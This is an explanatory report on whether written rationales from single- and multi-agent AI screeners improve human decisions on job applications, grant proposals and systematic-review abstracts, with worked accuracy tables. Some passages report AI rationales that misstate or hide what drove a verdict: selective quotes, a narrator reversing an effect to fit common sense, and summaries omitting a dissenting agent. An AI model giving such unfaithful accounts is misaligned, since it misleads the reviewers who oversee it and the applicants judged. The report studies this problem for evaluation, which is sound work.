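# Do written reasons from AI agents improve human screening decisions?

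## What is a screening decision, and what can an AI system give the person who makes it?

A screening decision is an early pass-or-reject choice that cuts a large pool of cases down to the ones worth a fuller look. Employers screen job applications before interviewing, research funders screen proposals before sending them to specialist reviewers, and hospitals sort patients by how soon they need a doctor. Many organisations now use AI systems that recommend which cases to pass, while a person makes the final decision. The newer systems use one or more large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and can attach a paragraph of reasons to every recommendation.

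Written reasons from an AI system might change people's decisions, and they might also improve them. These are separate effects, because a person can follow advice more closely without deciding any better.

### Job applications, funding proposals and abstracts

Hiring is the most familiar case. Walker (2026), in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*, cites figures from the recruiting firm Ashby showing that recruiters process about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021. HR Dive reported that, in data from another firm, Employ, jobs drew an average of 257.6 applications in 2025, up from 207.2 the year before. People or software must reject nearly all of these applications before interviews start.

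Funders also have little time for each application. Applications to twelve research funders in six countries rose by 57 per cent between 2022 and 2025, according to *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), whose researchers suspect that AI-written proposals account for a good part of the rise. MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social ventures, received more than 2,900 applications in 2025. It estimated that screening them by hand would take over 190 hours, or about four minutes each. Its staff normally reject around half at this stage. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, lists the five criteria they apply, in order: the application must be complete and intelligible, the product must have reached the prototype stage, it must address the funder's question, it must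 depend on technology, and the application as a whole must be good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

The third example comes from medicine and other research fields. A systematic review gathers every study that bears on a question. It starts with a database search, which returns far too many records, so researchers read the titles and abstracts and discard what looks irrelevant. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* describes one review that started with 21,116 records, of which 322 remained after abstract screening and 25 after full-text reading. Each record takes little time to screen. Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, estimate 0.9 minutes per abstract, while the two reviewers in *ReviewGenie*, a test of an automated screener, averaged 3.5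 minutes.

All three involve a large pool and a few minutes, at most, for each case. Less obviously, hardly anyone looks at the rejected cases again. An employer finds out how its new hires perform but almost never finds out how the people it turned away would have performed. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, call the failures of screening "by construction, invisible". Recruiters seem to know this. Only 21 per cent of those in a survey that Walker cites were "very confident" that their systems did not screen out qualified people.

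### What the system can show

Suppose a small company asks a health fund for money to develop a solar-powered vaccine refrigerator. The application and everything in the table are invented, but each row shows a form of output that a real system could give the reviewer.

| Form of output | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Score | 45 out of 100 |
| Verdict | Reject |
| Influential features | Average application: 60. Working prototype: +12. No cost figures: −15. Tested at one site only: −8. Short application: −4. |
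| Quoted evidence | "We ran one unit for six weeks in a rural clinic." "Unit costs will be determined in a later phase." |
| Written rationale | The applicants have a working prototype and address a real need. However, they do not state what a unit costs or who would pay for repairs, and six weeks in one clinic is too short a trial to show that vaccines stay safe in all seasons. The proposal is not ready for outside review. |

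A verdict is often a score with a cut-off. The tool in MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* gave each application a "passing probability" and sorted it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". Somebody has to choose the cut-off. Lane and colleagues set theirs at 75 per cent on each criterion so that the system would reject more than half of the pool, as the organisers wanted, and they concede that the figure was somewhat arbitrary. They also warn that the percentages a language model produces are not true probabilities. A reviewer who sees only "Reject" cannot tell how far the case fell below the cut-off.

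An opaque recommendation is a score or verdict shown without reasons. Studies often call this kind of recommendation "black-box". A rationale is a written reason shown with a recommendation, and some studies call it a narrative explanation.

The feature list and the rationale are produced in different ways, though both seem to answer the question "why?". Feature lists come from an older family of methods, developed mostly for statistical models that compute a score from a fixed set of inputs. One simple method is to change a single input, leave the others alone, run the model again and record how far the score moves. Repeating this for every input gives each one a weight. The weights describe how the model behaves, including behaviour its owners would not want. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports a lending experiment in which explanations revealed that an AI's risk predictions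 penalised borrowers who were female or not White. In the invented case above, the list shows that the model took four points off because the application was short, although its length has nothing to do with refrigerators.

A language model writes a rationale by producing one word or word fragment after another, following patterns it learned from a large amount of text. This process doesn't measure what led to the verdict, so Lane and colleagues treat such rationales as plausible narratives that fit the output, not as accounts of how the model reached it. A reader of the rationale in the table would not learn that length had affected the verdict. The rationale can still be useful because the reviewer can check its claim (no unit cost) against the application in seconds, and can dispute a sentence more easily than a weight of −15.

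Quoted evidence is the easiest of the five to verify, because the reader can check whether the words appear in the application. But accurate quotes can still mislead if they are selective. A system that has chosen "Reject" can quote two damaging sentences and leave out the page where the applicant answers them.

### Two kinds of error

A reviewer makes a false negative error by rejecting a case that deserved to pass, and a false positive error by passing a case that deserved rejection. If 40 of 100 applications deserve to pass, and the reviewer passes 30 of those 40 and 15 of the other 60, the reviewer has made 10 false negative errors and 15 false positive errors.

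| | Reviewer passes | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserves to pass | 30 | 10 (false negatives) | 40 |
| Deserves rejection | 15 (false positives) | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The reviewer decides 75 of the 100 cases correctly, so accuracy is 75 per cent. The reviewer rejects a quarter of the deserving applications, and a third of the applications that go forward should have been rejected.

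A more lenient colleague might pass 36 of the deserving 40 and 27 of the other 60. That makes 4 false negatives and 27 false positives, or 31 errors in all, so the colleague's accuracy is 69 per cent, lower than the stricter reviewer's. But if a false negative does ten times as much harm as a false positive, the stricter reviewer's errors add up to 115 units of harm (10 × 10 + 15) and the lenient colleague's to 67 (4 × 10 + 27). The lenient colleague does less harm whenever a false negative is more than twice as harmful as a false positive.

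Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, use the ten-to-one ratio for abstract screening. A relevant study that a reviewer wrongly discards may be permanently lost, weakening the review's conclusions, whereas an irrelevant one that is kept only wastes some reading time later. They add that the people responsible for a review should set the ratio, since a broad survey of a field can tolerate gaps better than a formal review. They also describe a small language model that rejected all 4,496 abstracts it classified. Because only 172 were relevant, it was right 96 per cent of the time despite missing every relevant study.

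Which error matters more varies by field. A funder of early-stage inventions has reason to fear false negatives, because one rejected idea may have been worth more than all the ideas it accepted. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a business summary of research on innovation screening, mentions Xerox, which stopped early work on Ethernet and PostScript. In fraud or compliance checks, letting a bad case through is more likely to be the serious mistake, and a reviewer who rejects too readily may suit the organisation well. In hiring, the two errors affect different people. An employer with 291 applicants for one post can reject several good ones and still hire somebody good. The good applicants it rejected bear most of the harm, and the employer has little reason to count it.

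### Who decides what was correct?

The table is based on the assumption that 40 applications deserved to pass. In practice, somebody has to establish which applications deserve to pass, and for most screening there is no plain fact to look up. Some criteria come close to being factual, such as whether the refrigerator exists as a prototype. MIT Solve's screeners regard three of their five criteria as factual and the other two, completeness and overall quality, as matters of judgement. To measure accuracy on those two, researchers need a benchmark, which is another verdict that they agree to treat as right.

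One possible standard for judging a screening decision is the result of a fuller review. Wang and colleagues took 25 systematic reviews and compared each reviewer's decision on each abstract with the list of studies finally included. Single reviewers were wrong 10.76 per cent of the time. But about 18 per cent of the abstracts went forward and only 5.5 per cent ended up in the reviews, so more than half of the errors must have been abstracts that a reviewer passed and a later reading excluded. A reviewer who passes an abstract that looks relevant has arguably done the job properly, even if the study is later excluded. The benchmark also misses some wrongly rejected abstracts, which matter more. When both reviewers reject a relevant abstract, it never reaches the final list, so both decisions count as correct.

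A panel of experts can judge every case, including those that screeners would have rejected. This suits funding proposals. In the most recent analysis of the MIT Solve experiment, a false negative is an idea that evaluators rejected but an independent expert panel thought should advance (Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). However, experts disagree with one another, and so do careful screeners. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The two reviewers in *ReviewGenie* reached 0.89. In *Digitally supported interprofessional interaction in healthcare*, a review that started from about 15,300 abstracts, the pairs of screeners averaged 0.22. Unclear criteria can cause some of the disagreement. Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLMs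 in Title-Abstract Screening*, found kappas of 0.52 to 0.77 between language models and human experts, and traced some of the disagreements to key terms with unclear boundaries. In such cases, it is not obvious that either side made an error.

Later outcomes, such as whether the product sold or the new employee stayed, seem more reliable but exist only for the cases that passed. De Freitas and colleagues note that a rejected idea typically never gets built, so there is no result to compare the decision with. An organisation could find out how rejected cases would have turned out by passing a few of them at random, at some expense.

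The easiest benchmark to obtain is the record of past human decisions. UKRI, the main public funder of research in the United Kingdom, plans a trial that will compare an AI's conclusions about old applications with the decisions people made at the time. Such a trial can show whether the AI would have changed the outcome, but it cannot by itself show which decision was right. An AI would match the record perfectly if it repeated every old mistake, and would score lower if it avoided one. *ReviewGenie* illustrates this problem with a blind second review of 24 abstracts that the human reviewers had included and the automated screener had rejected. The second review supported the screener's decision on all 24.

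### Agreement is not accuracy

Studies of AI advice often measure the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the person's decision matches the AI's recommendation. This rate is easy to compute because it requires no benchmark, but that also makes it easy to over-interpret.

Suppose an AI is right about seven applications out of ten. A reviewer working alone is also right about seven: five of the seven that the AI gets right and two of the three that it gets wrong. Her decisions match the AI's in six cases, the five where both are right and the one where both are wrong. She then sees the AI's recommendations and changes two of her decisions to match, correcting a mistake in one case and abandoning a correct decision in the other. She now agrees with the AI in eight cases, but she is still right in seven.

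Over-reliance is following a wrong recommendation, which she does twice after seeing the advice. A productive override is rejecting a wrong recommendation and thereby deciding correctly, which she still does once. Her other disagreement with the AI is an unproductive override, because the AI was right.

The advice caused only one of the two cases of over-reliance, because she would have got the other wrong anyway. Telling the two apart requires knowing what people decide without advice, and those decisions can often match the AI's. Lane and colleagues report that in the MIT Solve experiment, screeners who couldn't see the AI's verdicts still matched them 54 per cent of the time.

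## How do several AI agents produce a recommendation with reasons?

An agent is a language model that carries out one part of a task. It has a role, instructions and sometimes tools, such as web search or access to an employer's files. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task, check one another's work or argue before producing a joint output.

Developers often create several agents by running one language model many times under different instructions, so the "hiring manager" and the "assistant" in a recruitment system may be the same model. The roles usually imitate those in a human team. In *An Interactive Multi-Agent System for Evaluation of New Product Concepts*, Xuan, Ai and Lee (2026) gave eight agents specialisms such as marketing or research and development, and had them discuss whether proposed products were technically feasible and likely to sell. The system's ranking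 of a set of display monitor concepts was consistent with that of senior industry experts.

### One job application, step by step

Lo, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Hiring with LLMs*, describe a résumé screener with four agents. They divide the work so that an employer can change the scoring criteria without disturbing the other steps, and a recruiter can look at what each step produced. The table follows an invented applicant who has two years' experience in human resources (HR) and wants to be an HR director.

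| Agent | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor | The résumé | The résumé's content under fixed headings: post applied for, self-evaluation, skills, work experience, basic information, education |
| Evaluator | The sorted content, the post, and relevant passages from the employer's documents | Five scores: self-evaluation 0.8 out of 1, skills 1.5 out of 2, work experience 1.0 out of 4, basic information 1.0 out of 1, education 1.5 out of 2 |
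| Summariser | The applicant's profile, the job requirements and the five scores | A paragraph on strengths and weaknesses |
| Score formatter | The five scores | The same scores as a plain row of numbers that other software can sort |

The extractor's job includes inferring missing details and recognising skills that the résumé only implies, so the profile may list a skill that the applicant never claimed. Every later step depends on this profile. Lo and colleagues present it as an advantage that recruiters can follow the process without opening the résumé, but a recruiter who doesn't open it can't tell what the extractor added.

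The evaluator gets its background knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant text and adds it to the model's instructions. The employer uploads documents such as job requirements, lists of valued certificates or university rankings. The software splits them into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It converts the job query in the same way and compares it with every passage by calculating the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The software adds every passage that scores at least 0.3 to the evaluator's instructions.

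These instructions also specify the job, so the same résumé can get different scores for different jobs. Two years' experience might score 3.5 out of 4 for an internship and 1.0 for a directorship. The employer can add a summary of the résumés of its most successful past hires, which makes its past preferences part of the standard.

The summariser writes the rationale after the evaluator has set the scores. It contains three sub-agents: a "CEO" that considers leadership, a "CTO" that considers technical expertise and an "HR" agent that considers soft skills and cultural fit. They discuss the applicant and agree on feedback based on the scores. If the evaluator passes on only a number, the sub-agents have to guess why work experience earned 1.0 out of 4. The applicant's two years of experience are an obvious explanation and quite possibly the right one.

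The paper's two samples of feedback are addressed to the applicant. One praises the applicant's background in HR administration, then recommends adding figures, such as the number of candidates recruited, and making the formatting consistent. This would help someone revise a résumé, but a recruiter deciding whether to pass or reject the application would not learn the score or which weakness lowered it the most.

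Lo and colleagues tested the scores on 105 anonymised résumés, mostly for HR posts, which HR professionals had also scored. They report correlations only for résumés that the professionals had put near the top or the bottom, which leaves out the borderline applicants for whom a recruiter would most want help. Within the top and bottom tenth, the correlation between the system's scores and the professionals' was 0.84, against 0.70 for a single model doing the whole job. Within the top and bottom fifth, the correlations were much closer, at 0.70 and 0.67. The average error, which does include borderline applicants, was 0.90 points out of 10, against 1.08 for the single model. The multi-agent version also had the retrieved documents, which the single model apparently lacked, so the comparison cannot show how much dividing the work among agents contributed. A second test removed only the extractor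 agent, which lowered seven of the twelve correlations in the paper and raised three.

### Other ways to divide the work

An employer's criteria can enter the process earlier and more explicitly. *Agentic AI for Human Resources* (Yuksel, Anees and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model first writes a list of criteria (a rubric) for the post, and agents then assess each applicant against each criterion. To rank applicants, the model compares them in small groups, and a statistical procedure combines the results of these "mini-tournaments" into one order. An applicant's place then depends partly on who else applied, which a rationale about that applicant alone would not show.

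Spelling out the criteria seems to help. *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) tested 22 downloadable models on abstract screening using F2, a score that gives more weight to finding relevant studies than to avoiding irrelevant ones. When the instructions asked whether an abstract met the review's inclusion criteria, F2 was 17 per cent higher than with a generic request to classify it. Also requiring the model to reason about the exclusion criteria raised the gain to 28.8 per cent.

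Other designs have agents check one another. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* to find clinical trials that fit a review's criteria. Several screening agents label each trial "yes", "no" or "maybe" and give a brief rationale. The agents have deliberately different instructions. A "strict regulator" would rather reject an eligible trial than pass an ineligible one, while a "permissive clinician" accepts a trial that fits the clinical intent even if the wording is imperfect. An inspector agent compares the labels and, if they differ, sends each screening agent follow-up questions. If the agents still disagree after a set number of rounds, or agree on "maybe", the trial goes to a person. A summary agent compiles the final list.

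Ren and colleagues tested this on more than 2,200 lung cancer trials, 213 of which three human reviewers had judged eligible. A single agent running on a DeepSeek model found 58.3 per cent of the eligible trials. Five agents on the same model, with up to three rounds of questions, found 92.6 per cent, but that figure includes a person's rulings on about 150 trials. In another version, a majority vote settled the disagreements, leaving the person about 13 trials. On F1, which balances missed trials against wrongly included ones, the single agent scored 0.736, the majority-vote version 0.859 and the version with full human review 0.955, so the agents accounted for a little over half of the improvement and the person for the rest. The benefit also depends heavily on the model. A Gemini model found 99.1 per cent of eligible trials on its own, and the full procedure raised that to 99.5 per cent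 while processing about five times as much text.

An audit agent checks the finished work of other agents. *A Multi-Agent Audit Framework for High-Stakes Reasoning* (Ye, Yu and Zhang, 2026) applies this to depression screening. One agent extracts symptoms from an interview transcript, a second looks up psychiatric criteria, and a third writes a diagnostic rationale and predicts the patient's score on the PHQ-8, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. The audit agent then compares the result with the transcript and corrects anything the transcript does not support. It most often lowered severity estimates that were too high, for instance because a patient had spoken emotionally about temporary exhaustion.

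With the best of three models, the mean error fell from 5.35 points for a single agent to 5.02 for all four. The audit agent accounts for only part of this improvement, since the other three reached 5.24 without it. A single model that wrote out its reasoning before answering reached 5.18, about half of the full improvement. These results come from only 37 test interviews. Each severity band is five points wide, so an average error of five points will still put many patients in the wrong band, though Ye and colleagues fairly argue that even a small reduction matters near the boundaries.

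### Voting, debate and adjudication

A system that asks several models for their opinions has to combine them into one output. Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade (2026) compared three methods of doing this in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Abstract Screening towards Automated Systematic Reviews*. They used three small models from 2024 (GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and 28 medical reviews with 66,622 records in total. Each model answered a question about every inclusion criterion and gave its reasoning.

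The method they call majority voting actually takes the mean of the three models' scores. In the debate, each model saw the others' answers and reasoning and could revise its own. For adjudication, a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, either gave its own verdict or graded the three answers so that better ones counted for more. The table shows the grading version, which did slightly better. "Work saved" is the share of records that reviewers could leave unread while still finding 95 per cent of the relevant studies, minus the share they could leave unread if they read in random order.

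| Method | Work saved, 8 reviews of diagnostic tests | Work saved, 20 reviews of treatments | Cost for all 28 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 53% | 48% | $13 |
| Averaging three models | 68% | 61% | $111 |
| Debate, then averaging | 58% | 59% | $526 |
| Adjudication by a larger model | 59% | 53% | $1,613 |

Averaging the models' scores needed the least computation of the ways to combine them, and it worked best. Akinseloyin and colleagues attribute this to the models' diversity. Averaging removes errors only if the models make different ones, and the rank correlations between these models' scores were only about 0.5. After the debate their scores were much more alike, so averaging could correct less. Debate did help the weakest model, Claude 3 Haiku, raising its work saved on the diagnostic reviews from 41 to 54 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Flash mostly kept to its original answers.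 The adjudicator, a model from the same family as Gemini 1.5 Flash, rated it the best of the three in about half of all cases. This might be favouritism, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was also the strongest of the three.

Newer models leave less room for improvement. In Zabaleta and Lin's test, the best vote among five strong configurations reached an F2 of 0.808, compared with 0.786 for the best single model.

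Averaging, however, produces one number but leaves the reviewer with three separate sets of reasons, which may contradict one another. A debate or an adjudicator can produce a single text that a reviewer has time to read, but in this comparison both cost more and screened less well.

### What the tests measured

The studies so far compare a system's output with a human benchmark. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (Filatova, Zelenchuk and Filatov, 2025) also measures speed. The system's agents build a profile of each applicant for a software engineering post, check it against public sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub, and score technical fit, cultural fit and risks. A recruiter then receives a report on the ten best applicants that explains where each one lost points.

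In a test with 64 applicants, the system needed 1.70 hours per qualified candidate and an experienced recruiter needed 3.33. These figures come from a formula, not from a stopwatch:

hours per qualified candidate = screening time ÷ (share of suitable applicants × recall) + interview time ÷ precision

Recall is the share of suitable applicants that the screener passes, and precision is the share of passed applicants who are suitable. An applicant counts as suitable if the experienced recruiter chose them, so that recruiter scores 100 per cent on both. The system passed 16 of the recruiter's 21 choices and two other people, which gives a recall of 76 per cent and a precision of 89 per cent. The system still scores higher on the formula because it processes 3.28 applicants an hour against the recruiter's 1.07. But the formula has no separate term for the time a recruiter spends reading the reports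 and checking their claims, which the design requires somebody to do. A second recruiter, with about a year's experience, agreed with the first on 54 of the 64 applicants, and the system agreed with the first on 57.

None of these tests measured whether a rationale changed a person's decision. Lo and colleagues, Akinseloyin and colleagues, and Filatova and colleagues compared outputs with earlier human judgements. Ren and colleagues came closest, because a person ruled on the disputed trials, but they did not compare rulings made with and without the agents' rationales. Ye and colleagues graded the rationales, giving their four-agent system 91.3 per cent for interpretability against 61.5 per cent for a model that answered directly. That grade measures whether the text cites relevant evidence from the interview, and no clinician used the text to make a decision.

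### Does the rationale report what led to the verdict?

A faithful rationale reports what led the system to its recommendation. A rationale can be true of the applicant and sound sensible without being faithful. For example, the invented applicant does have only two years' experience, but if the evaluator would have given the same 1.0 to somebody with ten years, the short experience was not the reason for the score.

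The order of the steps affects how much a reader can learn from a rationale. In Lo and colleagues' design, the reasons come after the scores and cannot have influenced them. In Akinseloyin and colleagues' design, each model first writes an answer with its reasoning, and a separate language model then scores that text by estimating how positive it is. The wording of the reasons therefore affects the score, which caused a problem in the debate. A model that had changed its mind might criticise its earlier answer, and the scoring model could mistake this for criticism of the abstract, so at that stage they scored only the answers, without the reasoning. Filatova and colleagues calculate the final score as a weighted average of technical and cultural fit minus a risk penalty. If their report attributes a loss of 0.2 to the penalty, that is correct, but the recruiter has only the agent's own explanation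 of why it set the penalty at 0.2.

To measure faithfulness, researchers need an independent record of what drove the output. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026; XAI is short for explainable AI) has such a record because it explains the predictions of a conventional statistical model with a fixed set of inputs. A method called SHAP assigns each input a positive or negative share of the prediction. One agent, the narrator, turns the four largest shares into a short text. A checking agent extracts the claims from the text and compares them with the SHAP table to see whether the text correctly states the inputs' order of importance, the direction in which each one pushed the prediction, and their values.

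He and Martens started with 100 narratives on subjects such as credit risk, strokes and exam results, 30 of which contained at least one error. After three rounds of checking and rewriting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, only three did. This is a large reduction, although the starting error rate was unusually high because they generated four batches and deliberately chose the worst to leave room for improvement.

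Some of the errors were serious. For one student, the SHAP table showed that a lack of family support had raised the predicted chance of passing the exam, but the narrator wrote that it had lowered the chance, which is what most people would expect. This kind of error is worrying for screening because reviewers most need to know a system's reasons when they are strange, and a narrator that replaces strange reasons with sensible ones makes a faulty model look sound.

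Adding another agent to make the text flow better undid nearly all of the progress. This agent sometimes recommended grouping similar factors together, or reversing the direction of an effect to fit common sense. With it, 25 to 28 of the 100 narratives still contained errors at the end.

He and Martens measured how often the narratives misreported the main factors, but not how often they omitted something that mattered. The narratives covered four inputs while the datasets had between 8 and 40, so each text left out inputs that may have affected the prediction. He and Martens also assumed that the SHAP table was correct. A language model that reads a whole résumé comes with no such table, so a checking agent can confirm that the applicant has two years' experience but cannot confirm what produced the 1.0.

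Ye and colleagues' audit agent likewise compares the rationale with the interview. Rationales from the four-agent system contained unsupported or invented claims in 7.6 per cent of cases, against 29.7 per cent for a model that answered directly. They were more accurate about the patient, but may not have been more accurate about how the system arrived at its score.

Researchers could measure omissions without a SHAP table by changing one input at a time, as when making a feature list. If deleting the university's name from a résumé changes the score, and the original rationale didn't mention the university, then the rationale omitted something that affected the score. Repeating this with many résumés and details would give a rate of omission. None of the studies described here ran such a test, so they don't show how often screening agents' rationales omit something that affected the score,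 or whether checking agents make such omissions rarer.

A summariser can also leave out disagreement. Suppose the "CEO" and "HR" agents favour an applicant and the "CTO" agent objects. The recruiter may receive one balanced paragraph that mentions a technical weakness but not that an agent would have rejected the applicant because of it. Ren and colleagues' second test, on trials for colorectal cancer, suggests how much information this could lose. Their agents agreed on 1,684 of 1,784 records and accepted 14 of those. Two people read the 100 records that the agents disagreed about and found 24 eligible trials, more than the agents had agreed to accept.

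## Why might reasons lead to better decisions than a score?

### What a reason adds

A reviewer who sees "45 out of 100" next to the application for a solar-powered refrigerator can accept the score, ignore it, or read the whole application to see whether she agrees. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* that people find it hard to check a prediction when they cannot see how the AI made it.

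A written reason might mention evidence she missed. With four minutes per application, she could easily overlook a sentence on page nine about a trial that lasted six weeks in one clinic. If the reason points it out, she knows more about the case, which could improve her decision even if she ignores the AI's verdict.

A reason can also expose a mistake. Suppose the system rejects the application because "the applicants have no working prototype", but the reviewer has just seen photographs of one. She now knows that the rejection is based on an error, which a score of 45 would not have revealed. Even when she doesn't already know that a claim is wrong, checking two or three specific claims should take less time than assessing the application from the beginning.

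People outside the decision can use reasons too. A rejected applicant can reply to "you do not state what a unit costs" but not to a score of 45. An auditor who reads 500 rationales may notice that the system keeps marking small charities down for lacking something the funder never asked for.

The benefits to the reviewer depend on her reading the rationale critically, and the cheaper checking is, the likelier she is to do it.

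### The cost of checking

In many experiments, people accepted wrong AI advice just as often when it came with an explanation. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it, rather than trusting advice merely because it has an explanation, as one common account holds. They argue that explanations failed in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. In one of these experiments, people guessed the calories in a photographed meal. The explanation listed the ingredients, but people would still have had to guess the calories in each one and add them up.

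Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the recommended exit, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could find the mistake.

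On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. Written directions ("left, up, right...") contained the same information but took a lot of work to follow, and participants given them over-relied as much as those given no explanation. A route that changed colour where it crossed a wall was much easier to check, and none of the 15 participants who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

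Participants also followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. In the last experiment, they could work with the AI's answer alone for 100 credits or accept fewer to see an explanation too. They gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for written directions.

This suggests that the value of a rationale depends on how much work it saves. A research abstract takes about a minute to read, so checking a paragraph of reasons against it saves almost no time. A 30-page proposal is more like the large maze, if the reasons direct the reviewer to the right place. Some claims are also easier to check than others. A reviewer can confirm from one quoted sentence that the refrigerator's applicants give no unit cost, but has to search the whole document to confirm that they never explain who would pay for repairs.

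However, a maze has one correct exit and a wrong route visibly breaks the rules, while the flaw in a bad argument for rejecting a proposal may be harder to see. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately used flawless explanations, and say they do not know whether their results extend to high-stakes decisions or to tasks without a correct answer. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) accepts that the theory can explain some failures of explanations but doubts that it generalises. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says that developers have few methods for producing explanations that take much less work to check than doing the task.

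### Reasons that let a reviewer verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. Finding a route through a maze takes a long search, but checking a proposed route is quick. Similarly, it can be very hard to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no connected points match, but anybody can check a finished colouring.

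Most explanations in earlier experiments showed only which inputs had influenced the AI, and a person can know that without knowing whether the answer is right. In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The highlighted words are positive, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible.

Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. In eight, people working with an AI and its explanations did better than both people alone and the AI alone. In three of those eight, people also did better than both when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. The other five used mazes, trivia questions, questions about Wikipedia articles and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Fok and Weld think the explanations made the AI's answers verifiable only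 in these five tasks.

The match is perfect, but the explanations were classified after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Still, putting reasons into words is not enough to improve decisions, since written rationales helped people answer trivia questions but did not help them predict stock prices.

Fok and Weld's theory also implies that spotting a bad reason helps a reviewer only to a limited extent. If a system that diagnoses lung cancer highlights something outside the lung, the doctor has good grounds to distrust the diagnosis. But the diagnosis may still be correct, and the doctor has to examine the scan from the beginning to find out. A reviewer who finds that the AI overlooked a prototype is in the same position, because the proposal might still deserve rejection for other reasons.

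A rationale can point to test results that show whether the refrigerator exists as a prototype, but no evidence it cites can settle whether the application as a whole deserves an outside reviewer's time. Fok and Weld list assessing loan applications among the tasks that may have no verifiable answer. If they are right, reasons should help more with MIT Solve's three factual criteria than with the two that require judgement.

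They also argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. If a rationale cites the six-week trial, the reviewer can assess that evidence whether or not it affected the AI's score.

An organisation choosing between a rationale and a bare score needs to know only whether people decide better with the rationale, not whether the person and the AI together beat either working alone. Fok and Weld cite several studies in which explanations improved decisions more than recommendations alone. In those studies the AI was much more accurate than the people, so the explanations may have worked simply by making people defer to it.

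### When does following the AI more often raise accuracy?

Suppose that an AI recommends "pass" or "reject" and is right with probability *p*. A reviewer follows it at rate *a* when it is right and at rate *b* when it is wrong. She decides correctly if she follows a right recommendation, which happens in a share *pa* of all cases. With only two options, she also decides correctly whenever she rejects a wrong recommendation, which happens in a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*). Her accuracy with the AI's help, or joint accuracy, is therefore

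joint accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

If a rationale makes her follow the AI more often, she gains when the AI is right and loses when it is wrong. The rationale improves her accuracy only if

*p* × (rise in *a*) > (1 − *p*) × (rise in *b*)

The table shows what would happen to 100 applications, under a more accurate and a less accurate AI, if a rationale raised *a* from 0.80 to 0.90 and *b* from 0.50 to 0.70.

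| | AI right 80 times: score only | AI right 80 times: with rationale | AI right 60 times: score only | AI right 60 times: with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 64 | 72 | 48 | 54 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 10 | 6 | 20 | 12 |
| **Correct decisions** | **74** | **78** | **68** | **66** |
| Decisions that match the AI's | 74 | 86 | 68 | 82 |

The same change in behaviour raises accuracy from 0.74 to 0.78 with the better AI and lowers it from 0.68 to 0.66 with the worse one. It does not affect accuracy when the AI is right two thirds of the time. The agreement rate rises sharply in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell which rationale did harm. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an extreme example in which an AI is right in two thirds of cases and people follow it in two thirds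 of cases, yet their accuracy could be anything from 33.3 to 100 per cent.

As models improve, the condition becomes easier to meet. When the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, a rationale raises accuracy if the rise in *a* is more than one nineteenth of the rise in *b*, so reasons that merely made people more compliant would probably meet the condition.

But the organisation might then ask what the reviewer contributes, because with the better AI in the table she makes 78 correct decisions with the rationale, and accepting every recommendation would have given 80. With the worse AI, she makes 68 correct decisions from the score alone, eight more than the AI, but only 66 with the rationale. In this example the rationale helps only where her overrides do more harm than good. To beat the AI, she has to make more productive overrides than unproductive ones, which gets harder as the AI improves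 because there are fewer wrong recommendations to find.

The calculation also treats *a* and *b* as independent of the AI's accuracy. A more accurate AI may make fewer obvious mistakes and argue more persuasively for the mistakes it still makes, so *b* may rise with *p*.

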